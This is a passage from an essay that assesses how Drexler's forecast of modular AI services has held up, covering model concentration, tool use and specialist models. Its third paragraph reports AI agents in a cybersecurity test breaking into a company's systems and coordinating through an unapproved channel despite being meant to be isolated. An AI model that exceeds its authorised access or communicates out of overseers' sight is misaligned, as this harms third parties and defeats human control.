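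The post also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. One commenter replied that the field was moving the other way. Drexler had described a world of modular services, but three big laboratories each had one big model. Every copy of ChatGPT had the same memories and much the same values, and nothing suggested that the copies would form factions. The critic answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service with no long-term plans, and that its copies did not act together. General models could also still do modular work, just as a firm can divide its work among people who can each do many jobs. The commenter proposed making forecasts and checking them in two years.

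More than three years later, Drexler and the commenter were each right about something different. The commenter was right if unity means that a few networks perform most of the tasks. In October 2026, three companies, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made all of the top ten models on Arena's overall list. Another participant in the discussion recalled Drexler saying that he could imagine all the services being housed on one floor of DeepMind's building, so Drexler may not have minded the concentration, though he did expect more variety among the networks.

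If unity means acting together, the evidence is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and roughly 500 didn't. This was far more coordination than the critic had seen from GPT-4, but the agents hardly behaved as a single entity.

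Drexler's report is more accurate about services than about the networks inside them. Developers combine models with search, code and other tools, and they sell services for bounded tasks as well as open-ended agents. General models can call on specialist networks that predict protein structures or weather, much as he imagined high-level services calling on lower-level ones. His 2023 remark that developers would keep adapting general models for quality and cost also describes MedGemma and Tmax-9B well.

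He expected services to be divided by field more than they are. One model now handles contracts, chemistry homework and code, and the choice of a different model usually depends on how hard the question is or how much the customer will pay. He did expect some systems to hold broad knowledge, such as those for translation, but he expected each to serve a single task. Today a company that wants a new service usually starts by writing instructions for a rented general model, then trains a smaller one later if the bill gets large enough.
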